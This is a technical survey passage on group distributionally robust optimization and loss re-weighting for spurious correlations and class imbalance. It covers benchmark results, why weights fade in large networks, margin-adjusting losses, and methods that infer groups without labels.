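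Neural networks have non-convex losses, so group DRO can in principle find solutions that no fixed weights would give. The counterexample does not show how often this happens in practice.

### Group DRO against upweighting on the benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, upweighting (in the form of group oversampling) and group DRO by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 image network on Waterbirds and CelebA and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. For every method they tried several strengths of regularization, meaning limits on how closely the network can fit the training data, and stopped training when worst-group validation accuracy was highest. Test accuracies, in percent, were:

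| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| | Average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| | Average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| | Average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

Most of the improvement over ERM on the two image datasets also came from upweighting. Group DRO beat upweighting by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, but these leads are only about one and a half to two times the sampling error of the difference, because the worst groups have few test images. The leads largely disappeared in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues.

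On MultiNLI, upweighting did no better than ERM, while group DRO gained 11 points. Equal sampling draws each example of entailment with negation 44 times as often as an example from the largest group, regardless of the rare group's current loss. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can correct this during training because it lowers a group's weight once that group's loss falls below the rest.

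These gains depend on strong regularization or early stopping, because a network that fits every example already has a worst-group training loss near zero.

### Adjusting for group size

Training loss is a worse guide to test loss in a small group than in a large one. On Waterbirds, a group DRO model with a strong penalty on large parameters was 15.4 points more accurate on the training examples of its smallest group than on that group's test examples. For the largest group the gap was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term that grows as the group gets smaller:

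$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant to tune on validation data. The added term increases the weight of small groups, because the algorithm treats their losses as if they were higher. It leaves the gradient of each group's loss unchanged, because it does not depend on $\theta$. With $C = 2$, the addition is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the two adjusted losses are equal only when the training loss is 0.23 lower for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land. In ERM the same term would have no effect, because it would add a constant to the average loss.

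The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps between training and test accuracy varied less, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. A constant that is too large overcompensates. With $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

### When the worst group is only the noisiest

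A group can have a high loss because its labels are noisy or its examples are inherently hard to predict. Giving the group more weight cannot remove that part of the loss, but it can make the model worse on the other groups. In the two-group example above, 0.2 of group 2's loss remains whatever the value of $\theta$. That 0.2 still causes group DRO to move $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.6, which raises group 1's loss.

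One solution is to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable on that group. The difference is called excess loss, excess risk or regret. In the example, the excess losses are $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$, and minimizing the larger one gives $\theta = 0.5$.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which the choice of objective matters more. The task is to estimate a mean with squared loss, and the only allowed estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability.

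| Estimate | Loss, constant data | Loss, noisy data | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6 because its worst loss is slightly lower, even though it is far from the constant distribution's mean of 0.1. Minimizing the worst regret selects 0.3, which is 0.2 away from both true means. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) notes that group DRO is especially prone to this problem because its groups can differ so much.

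Choosing a model by regret can also select the worse one. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case in which one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and a second has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second model is clearly preferable, but a third has no loss on the first distribution and a loss of 1 on the second. Relative to this third model, the first two both have a regret of about 0.5 on the first distribution, and the tiny difference between their regrets is enough to select the worse one. Regret also requires an estimate of the best achievable loss, which usually means training an additional model.

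To remedy this without such an estimate, Zhang and colleagues propose minimizing the average of the $k$ highest group losses. Each group then receives at most $1/k$ of the weight, so one outlier group cannot dominate training.

### Mixing training data for language models

Language models need a correction like this because their loss on a text depends heavily on how predictable that type of text is. Oren and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 10% restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and 90% news. On reviews, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 43, compared with 32 for a model trained on reviews alone. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better.

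They grouped the sentences by topic with a clustering method and minimized the loss on the worst mixture of topics. With the plain loss, training concentrated almost entirely on difficult material such as long news stories, so they subtracted an estimate of each topic's inherent unpredictability, using a simple model of word pairs. Compared with ordinary training, the corrected method lowered perplexity by 5.5 points on Yelp reviews and by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

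Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to decide how much text from each source a language model should train on. They first trained a small reference model in the ordinary way, then a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. The groups were 22 sources such as Wikipedia, books and web pages. At each step they measured the excess loss $\lambda_i$ of the proxy over the reference model on source $i$, counting negative values for single tokens as zero, and updated the weights $\alpha_i$ of the $k$ sources:

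$$\alpha_i' = \alpha_i \, e^{\eta\lambda_i}, \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow (1-c)\frac{\alpha_i'}{\sum_j \alpha_j'} + \frac{c}{k}$$

The constant $c = 0.001$ keeps every weight above zero. Xie and colleagues averaged these weights over the proxy's training, then discarded the proxy and used the averages as the sampling proportions for training a model with 8 billion parameters.

The share of general web text from one large collection rose from 11% to 61%, while that of medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. The large model matched the accuracy of a model trained on the default mixture after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and its final accuracy was 6.5 points higher on average. Its loss was lower on all 22 sources, including those whose shares fell. Using the proxy's loss without subtracting the reference model's did not achieve the same gains.

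The proxy itself, with 1 billion parameters, did worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources. However, a new model that sampled data according to the proxy's weights beat the ordinary model on 19 of them. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy did worse because it reweighted the loss instead of resampling the data, which fits the evidence that oversampling gives steadier gradients.

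Newer work uses *DoReMi* as a baseline. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) compares it with a search over data mixtures, and *GRAPE* (2025) applies group DRO to a set of target tasks, giving priority to those that improve most slowly. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) points out that large language models usually see each text only once, so the loss measurements for each source are noisy and the weights can swing widely. Finding a stable mixture may then take a large part of the training data.

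### Preference training and reasoning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a pretrained language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the response people preferred relative to the one they rejected. If the preferences come from different groups of people, the average loss favors the largest group. Group robust preference optimization, which *FairPO* (2025) builds on, minimizes the worst group's DPO loss using the same kind of adaptive weights as group DRO. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), which covers questions about European financial regulation, describes scaling the weights by group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage.

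Group DRO's gains can be small. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, divided preference data into six clusters and changed the clusters' proportions at test time, the kind of shift that group DRO should handle. The group-robust objective alone raised worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 76.8% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and made no difference for one with 1 billion. Making the smaller model robust to small changes in the prompts helped more, raising worst-group accuracy to 80.4%, and combining both methods with protection against wrong preference labels raised it to 81.7%. Jian and Yang designed these additions to relax group DRO's assumption that the data within each group stay the same. Automatic clusters may also fail to match the groups on which a model does badly.

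Reinforcement learning for reasoning creates a different difficulty, because its loss can be a poor basis for group weights. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the average for that problem. The "group" in GRPO is this set of answers, not a part of the data. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, none is above average and the problem contributes no gradient. The GRPO loss can therefore be the same for a task that the model has mastered and one that it always fails.

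*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the task weights by the actual rewards. Aiming strictly for the worst task put nearly all the weight on one task at a time while the others stagnated, so the method bases each task's weight on both its reward and its recent improvement. It also draws extra problems from tasks that often yield no gradient, so that each task's share of the useful examples matches its weight. On nine sets of puzzles, accuracy on the worst task was 16 points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a stronger variant. The settings that most strongly favored the worst task lowered average accuracy.

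Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group problems by how often the model has recently solved them, so the groups need no labels and change as the model improves. They show that exponential weights correspond to a softened maximum of the losses $L_b$ of the $B$ groups:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b}$$

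The soft maximum $\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{g=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the loss of group $g$ and $B$ is the number of groups, exceeds the largest group loss by at most $(\log B)/\eta$. For group losses of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, its gradient gives the worst group 68% of the weight when $\eta = 1$ and 99.7% when $\eta = 5$. A small $\eta$ therefore keeps the weight from collapsing onto one group.

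In a test on mathematics problems, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6%. On a set of harder benchmarks, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose by 5 to 7 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, although these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. Ramesh and colleagues consider the GRPO loss a misleading signal, but Panaganti and colleagues compute their weights from it, and their gains suggest that it can still be useful when the groups reflect how often the model succeeds.

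## Why does re-weighting lose its effect in large networks?

Fixed weights and group DRO both change how much each example counts in the training loss. This matters most when a model cannot fit every example and has to trade one example's loss against another's, but a large network can fit them all. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what effect weights still have in such networks.

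They trained a convolutional network with SGD for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. In the early epochs, networks with a larger weight on dogs labeled more of the test images as dogs. The differences then shrank, and for most ratios the final network was indistinguishable from an unweighted one.

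The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The 82% is slightly inflated because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine runs.

The effect of re-weighting faded slowly, starting long after the network classified every training example correctly. BERT, fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases, showed the same pattern but needed more than 100 epochs instead of the usual three or four. A short fine-tuning run can therefore end while the loss weights still have an effect.

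Byrd and Lipton also removed part of one class and reduced the other's weight by the same factor, but the networks still predicted the larger class too often. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these tests and again found that weights did not help deep networks on imbalanced CIFAR-10 data, although they helped simpler models.

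An ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, preserved part of the effect of re-weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. After 1,000 epochs, re-weighting still affected a residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, but it had no effect when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalization. They could not fully explain this result.

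### How margins outgrow the weights

Suppose there are two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the network predicts the sign of its output $f(x)$. An example's margin is $m = y f(x)$, which is positive if the prediction is correct and larger if the network is more confident. Cross-entropy is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is very close to $e^{-m}$ once the margin is large. Multiplying by a weight $w$ gives

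$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

Multiplying an example's loss by a weight $w$ has the same effect as subtracting $\log w$ from its margin. A weight of 100 subtracts 4.6, which is a large change for a margin of 2 and a small one for a margin of 50. The loss approaches zero only if the margins keep growing, so the subtraction matters less as training continues.

A toy example shows how quickly this happens. Take one majority and one minority example that share no features, so that each has its own parameter, equal to its margin. Gradient descent with very small steps follows $dm/dt = w e^{-m}$, and starting from zero this gives

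$$m(t) = \log(1 + wt)$$

With a weight of 100 on the minority example and 1 on the other, the margins at $t = 100$ are 9.2 and 4.6. At $t = 10^8$ they are 23.0 and 18.4. The difference stays at 4.6, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.25 and tends to 1. Predictions depend on the ratio rather than the difference, because doubling every parameter of a linear classifier leaves all its predictions unchanged.

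Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result for linear classifiers that can separate the training data. The parameters behave as

$$\theta(t) = \hat\theta \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \|\theta\|^2 \;\text{ subject to }\; y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so $\theta$ converges in direction to $\hat\theta$, the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. As the parameters grow, each example's loss shrinks exponentially with its margin, and soon only the examples with the smallest margins contribute noticeably to the gradient.

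Weights do not enter the definition of $\hat\theta$. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that gradient descent on the weighted loss reaches the same direction. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and extra copies of a point do not move the widest gap.

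Training approaches this limit extremely slowly, because the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$. Xu and colleagues show that weights change the constant in their bound, and large weights on examples near the boundary can speed up convergence. Weights can therefore affect a training run of ordinary length even though they don't change its limit.

Weights also have a lasting effect when the model cannot separate the data. Xu and colleagues prove that the solution for the inseparable part of the data is then finite and depends on the weights. This is consistent with Stromberg and colleagues' analysis of last-layer retraining, where the weights matter because there are fewer features than examples.

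### Do adaptive weights or a different loss avoid the problem?

Group DRO changes its weights during training, but this alone does not avoid the limit. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) studied any method that repeatedly weights the training examples and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. They found the same limit for linear models trained with logistic loss, provided that each example's weight settles at a positive value.

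Their result for squared loss, $\frac{1}{2}(f(x)-y)^2$, needs a different argument, because this loss reaches zero without infinite margins. Consider a linear model with more parameters than examples. Every gradient step adds some multiple of the training inputs to the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i q_i\,(f(x_i) - y_i)\,x_i$$

The total change in $\theta$ is therefore always a combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. The weights $q_i$ affect the path to this solution, but training always ends there if it reaches zero training loss.

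Zhai and colleagues checked this on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and found that ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also extended the squared-loss result to very wide networks, whose outputs stay close to those of a linear model throughout training. Networks used in practice can behave differently, so the theorem does not guarantee that the weights have no effect on them.

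The squared-loss argument also suggests that limiting the margins is not enough to preserve the effect of re-weighting. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) analyzes penalties such as label smoothing, which trains toward a probability of, say, 95% instead of 100%. These penalties give each example a finite best output instead of letting its margin grow without limit. But if a model can reach all of these outputs at once, re-weighting the examples does not change which outputs minimize the loss.

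### Why weights still help early in training

Re-weighting can help minority classes early in training, long before the network reaches its final solution. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network with Adam on four MNIST digit classes, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits only by step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it had learned all three distinctions more evenly by step 70.

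They explain the order with a simplified network that has freely adjustable features for each example and a squared loss. Training learns each distinction between classes at a time

$$T_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i \lambda_i}$$

in suitably scaled units. Here $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the distinction appears in the training labels, and $\lambda_i$ is the effect of the weights, equal to 1 in ERM. For two classes with $n$ examples each, $\sigma_i = \sqrt{n}$. With 100 and 10 examples per class, ERM therefore takes 3.2 times as long to distinguish the rare classes from each other as the common ones. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its size cancels this difference.

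Both versions of the simplified network end with the same outputs, so the result concerns slow fitting, not poor generalization.

### How regularization restores the effect

The fading of weights explains why group DRO depends so much on regularization in the experiments that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. They compared ERM and group DRO under three conditions: training to convergence with standard settings, training with a much stronger ℓ2 penalty, and stopping after a small, fixed number of epochs. The penalty was 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

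| Condition | Dataset | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
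| | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, both methods fit nearly every training example, so group DRO had almost nothing to improve. It made no difference on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI.

Regularization forces the network to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others. ERM then gives up accuracy on the small groups, while group DRO instead gives up accuracy on the larger ones. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% under standard settings to 21.3% with the strong penalty, while group DRO reached 84.6%. Regularization alone hurt the worst group in both image datasets, but group DRO achieved its largest gains only with regularization.

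Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO raised its worst-group accuracy by 17 points without extra regularization. The theory describes simplified models in the limit of infinite training, and this network may have been far from that limit. The network's batch normalization could also have preserved some of the effect of re-weighting, but the same type of network gained nothing on CelebA.

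The type of regularization also matters. Early stopping helped BERT on MultiNLI, but increasing the ℓ2 penalty did not. In Zhai and colleagues' squared-loss analysis of very wide networks, if the regularized model's training loss falls below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A penalty therefore changes little unless it is strong enough to make the training fit visibly worse.

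Byrd and Lipton pointed out that if weights work only in combination with a penalty or early stopping, their values alone don't determine how strong the correction is. Doubling a class's weight may have a large effect under one penalty and almost none under another, so the weights and the penalty have to be tuned together.

### Why larger networks can rely more on spurious features

A solution that ignores the weights can do harm if it generalizes worse to some groups than to others. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks trained with a re-weighted loss can do worse on minority groups than smaller ones.

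On CelebA, the narrowest version of a small residual network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images and 25.6% of its test images. As the network was widened, the training error fell to zero and the average test error fell too, but the worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, logistic regressions trained on random combinations of image features had their lowest worst-group test error, 26.6%, with only 90 combinations. Those that fit all the training data had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%.

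Their explanation is that large networks tend toward solutions that require less memorization. They tested it on artificial data with 3,000 points, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each point had 100 noisy core coordinates and 100 much less noisy spurious ones. Averaging the core coordinates gives the correct label for about 84% of the points, so a network that used only these would have to memorize about 480 exceptions. The spurious coordinates are almost always right for the majority and wrong for the minority, so a network that used only those would have to memorize about 300.

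Memorizing a point requires larger parameters, which gradient descent tends to avoid. Sagawa and colleagues prove this connection in a linear model with many noise coordinates. If the model uses the spurious feature, the squared size of its parameters needs to grow only with the number of minority points, whereas if it uses the core feature alone, that size must grow with the total number of points. When the imbalance is extreme enough, they prove that worst-group error is at least two thirds for a very large model and less than one quarter for a small one.

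The simulation results fit this account. Larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were the same size, in which case using the spurious coordinates would have left about 1,500 exceptions. They also did better when the spurious coordinates contained only noise. Deleting images to balance the groups also helped on CelebA, where a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best re-weighted network.

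*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regression, relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss as long as the test data have the same correlations as the training data.

### Which changes to the loss survive long training?

Several methods try to give rare classes larger margins directly by adjusting the logits, the scores that a network assigns to the labels before converting them to probabilities. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) derived the label-distribution-aware margin (LDAM) loss from a bound on test error. The loss requires a margin proportional to $n_y^{-1/4}$ for a class with $n_y$ examples, so a class of 50 gets 3.2 times the margin of a class of 5,000. They also proposed training without weights at first and adding them once the network has learned an initial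 set of features.

Logit adjustment, which Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, uses the class shares $\pi_y$. During training it adds $\tau \log \pi_y$ to each logit inside the loss:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x) + \tau\log \pi_y}}{\sum_c e^{f_c(x) + \tau\log \pi_c}}$$

The added term is more negative for rare classes, so the network has to produce larger raw logits for them. Alternatively, one can train normally and subtract $\tau \log \pi_y$ from each logit afterwards. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) applied the method to snake photographs, with 6,472 images of the most common species and 5 of the rarest. With $\tau = 1$, adjusting after training raises the rarest species' logit by 7.2 relative to the most common one's.

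With $\tau = 1$ and unlimited data, minimizing the adjusted loss also minimizes the class-balanced error. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) builds on this result. But the result does not apply to a large network that fits a limited training set perfectly.

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combined the different corrections in one formula, the vector-scaling loss. For two classes it is

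$$\ell = \omega_y \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_y}\, e^{-\Delta_y m}\right)$$

Here $\omega_y$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_y$ is an additive correction and $\Delta_y$ is a multiplicative correction. For large margins $m$, the loss is close to $e^{-(\Delta_y m - \iota_y - \log \omega_y)}$. The additive correction is therefore equivalent to a weight of $e^{\iota_y}$ and loses its effect in the same way. The multiplicative correction keeps its relative effect because its contribution to the exponent grows with the margin.

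Kini and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers on separable data. As the parameters grow, the solution approaches one where the required minority margin is $\Delta_-/\Delta_+$ times the majority margin, with $+$ denoting the minority. For example, setting $\Delta_+ = 0.5$ and $\Delta_- = 1$ requires twice the margin for the minority. The weights and additive terms do not affect this limit.

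Multiplicative scaling can slow minority learning at first. The minority needs a smaller $\Delta_y$ than the majority to benefit lastingly, but when all outputs are zero, $\Delta_y$ has the same effect on the gradient as a class weight, so the minority starts with the lower weight. Kini and colleagues therefore combine multiplicative and additive terms. The additive terms counteract the early disadvantage, and the multiplicative terms determine the final margins. They also propose a version with separate values for each group, which requires group labels in training.

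Wang and colleagues keep the ordinary weights and change the shape of the loss. For margins above some value $\beta$, their loss is

$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{[m - (\beta - 1)]^\alpha}$$

A polynomially-tailed loss decreases like a power of the margin instead of exponentially. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, a weighted example has a loss of $w/m = 1/(m/w)$, so the weight divides the margin instead of subtracting a constant from it, as it does under an exponential loss. Division has the same relative effect at any margin. For linear classifiers, Wang and colleagues prove that the limiting solution depends on the weights.

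The table shows the difference in a toy problem with two unrelated training examples. It gives the minority margin divided by the majority margin, with both starting at zero. For the polynomial loss, the calculation uses $2 - m$ for margins $m$ below 1.

| Correction for the minority | $t = 1$ | $t = 100$ | $t = 10^4$ | $t = 10^8$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
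| Weight of 100, or additive term of 4.6, with exponential loss | 6.66 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Multiplicative scaling, Δ = 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.41 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 2 |
| Weight of 100 with polynomial loss | 6.68 | 4.65 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |

The last limit is the cube root of 100, which helps explain an unusual recommendation by Wang and colleagues. For high-dimensional data in two clusters, they find that the minority weight should be close to the cube of the imbalance ratio. With nine times as many majority examples, that means a weight of 729 instead of 9. Each minority example then gets about nine times the margin of a majority example, which compensates for their smaller number. In this setting, the test error approaches zero with enough data, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth.

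In tests on an imbalanced two-class version of CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, neural networks trained with the weighted polynomial loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues also note that earlier work gave little guidance on how to choose multiplicative corrections.

A correction whose effect disappears in the limit of endless training can still work well in a training run of practical length. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six losses for models that classify cells, across nine settings. Class-balanced weights gave the largest combined gain on rare classes over ordinary cross-entropy, raising precision by 0.031 and recall (the share of a class's examples that the model finds) by 0.054. The LDAM loss came second, raising them by 0.026 and 0.040. Logit adjustment improved recall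 by a similar amount but had the lowest precision of all six losses, because it produced more false positives. The corrections in both class-balanced weights and LDAM disappear in the limit, so the limit is a poor guide to which loss will do best in practice.

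## What group information do these methods need, and what can replace it?

Most of the corrections described so far require knowing which group each example belongs to. The data come with class labels but usually not group labels, because someone has to record an attribute that isn't needed for the task, such as the background of a photograph.

Researchers use group labels in training, validation and testing. In training, the labels determine how much weight each group gets, as in group oversampling and group DRO. In validation, researchers use them to choose the regularization strength and stopping point by worst-group accuracy. In testing, researchers use them to evaluate the final model. Papers that describe a method as working "without group labels" often mean only that it doesn't use them in training.

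Group labels may be missing because they are expensive to collect. To label online comments by the demographic identities they mention, annotators have to check every comment for every identity, as Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice*. Labels may also be missing for privacy reasons. Many services do not ask users for sensitive information, and their operators may not know in advance which demographic groups need protection, as Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*.

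Sometimes nobody knows that the attribute matters. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, studied a collection of skin photographs in which about half of the benign cases show a brightly colored patch. A network scored 0.957 on all images but 0.922 when they left out the benign images with a patch. (The score, AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one.)

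There can also be too many groups. CivilComments records eight identities, and crossing all their combinations with the two labels would give 512 groups. NICO++, an image dataset that Yang and colleagues used in *Change is Hard*, has 60 classes and 6 attributes, and at least one of the 360 combinations has no training images.

### Using a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, treats the mistakes of a briefly trained network as a stand-in for the minority. It has two stages:

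1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of steps and collect the training examples it misclassifies, the error set $E$.
2. Train a new network in which each example in $E$ counts $\lambda$ times:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

JTT assumes that the first network fits the majority through the spurious feature and has not yet memorized the exceptions. If the first stage runs too long, the network fits every training example and the error set is empty. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range.

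JTT's error set on Waterbirds contained 87.5% of the training images of waterbirds on land. These images made up 19% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. More than half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, a majority group, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing the images of waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each image in the original error set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. JTT's benefit therefore seems to come from roughly rebalancing the groups and classes rather than from finding particularly informative images.

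Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks at the same time, one of them deliberately biased. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), who introduced it in *Learning from Failure*, train the biased network with a loss whose gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^q$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. With $q = 0.7$, an example with $p_y = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient and one with $p_y = 0.1$ keeps 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network weights each example by

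$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the second network. An example with $\ell_B = 2$ and $\ell_D = 0.5$ gets a weight of 0.8, while one with $\ell_B = 0.05$ and the same $\ell_D$ gets 0.09.

LfF works only if the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues tested this on a ten-digit version of Colored-MNIST in which color and digit were almost always linked. A network trained on this data to recognize digits was 50% accurate on data without the link, compared with 96% for a network trained on unlinked data. When the task was to recognize colors, the link did not measurably reduce accuracy.

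In the harmful case, the loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only after the loss on the majority was near zero. LfF uses this delay as its signal, and the length of the delay may depend on the optimizer. When 99.5% of the training images followed the link, LfF raised accuracy on unlinked data from 35% to 63%, slightly above the 60% that group DRO reached with group labels.

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) also starts from a biased model, but uses it to divide the training data into two parts, called environments. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) start from the principle that a good feature should have the same relationship to the label everywhere. If $\Phi(x)$ is the model's representation of an input, then for every value $h$ and any two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$,

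$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h, e_2]$$

EIIL trains a reference model with ERM, freezes it, and divides the examples into environments that violate this equation as strongly as possible. If the reference model uses only the background, one such division puts birds on their usual background in one environment and birds on the other background in the second. EIIL then trains a new network on the inferred environments, using group DRO or another method that uses environments. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups.

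How well EIIL divides the data depends on which feature the reference model uses. In the original Colored-MNIST, ERM learns color because color predicts the label better than the digit does. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the labels instead of 25%, ERM learned the digit and generalized well, but EIIL failed because it made the final network avoid the digit, the core feature. A hand-written rule that used only color worked as a reference model at every level of label noise, but writing it required knowing that color was the spurious feature.

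### Clustering features or early outputs

GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, looks for groups in a network's internal features rather than in its mistakes. It trains a network with ERM, takes the activations just before the last layer, reduces their dimension, and clusters the examples of each class separately. It chooses the number of clusters automatically, using a measure of how well they separate. It then trains a second network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. Standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, which matter most here, so GEORGE also searches for small clusters inside the larger ones.

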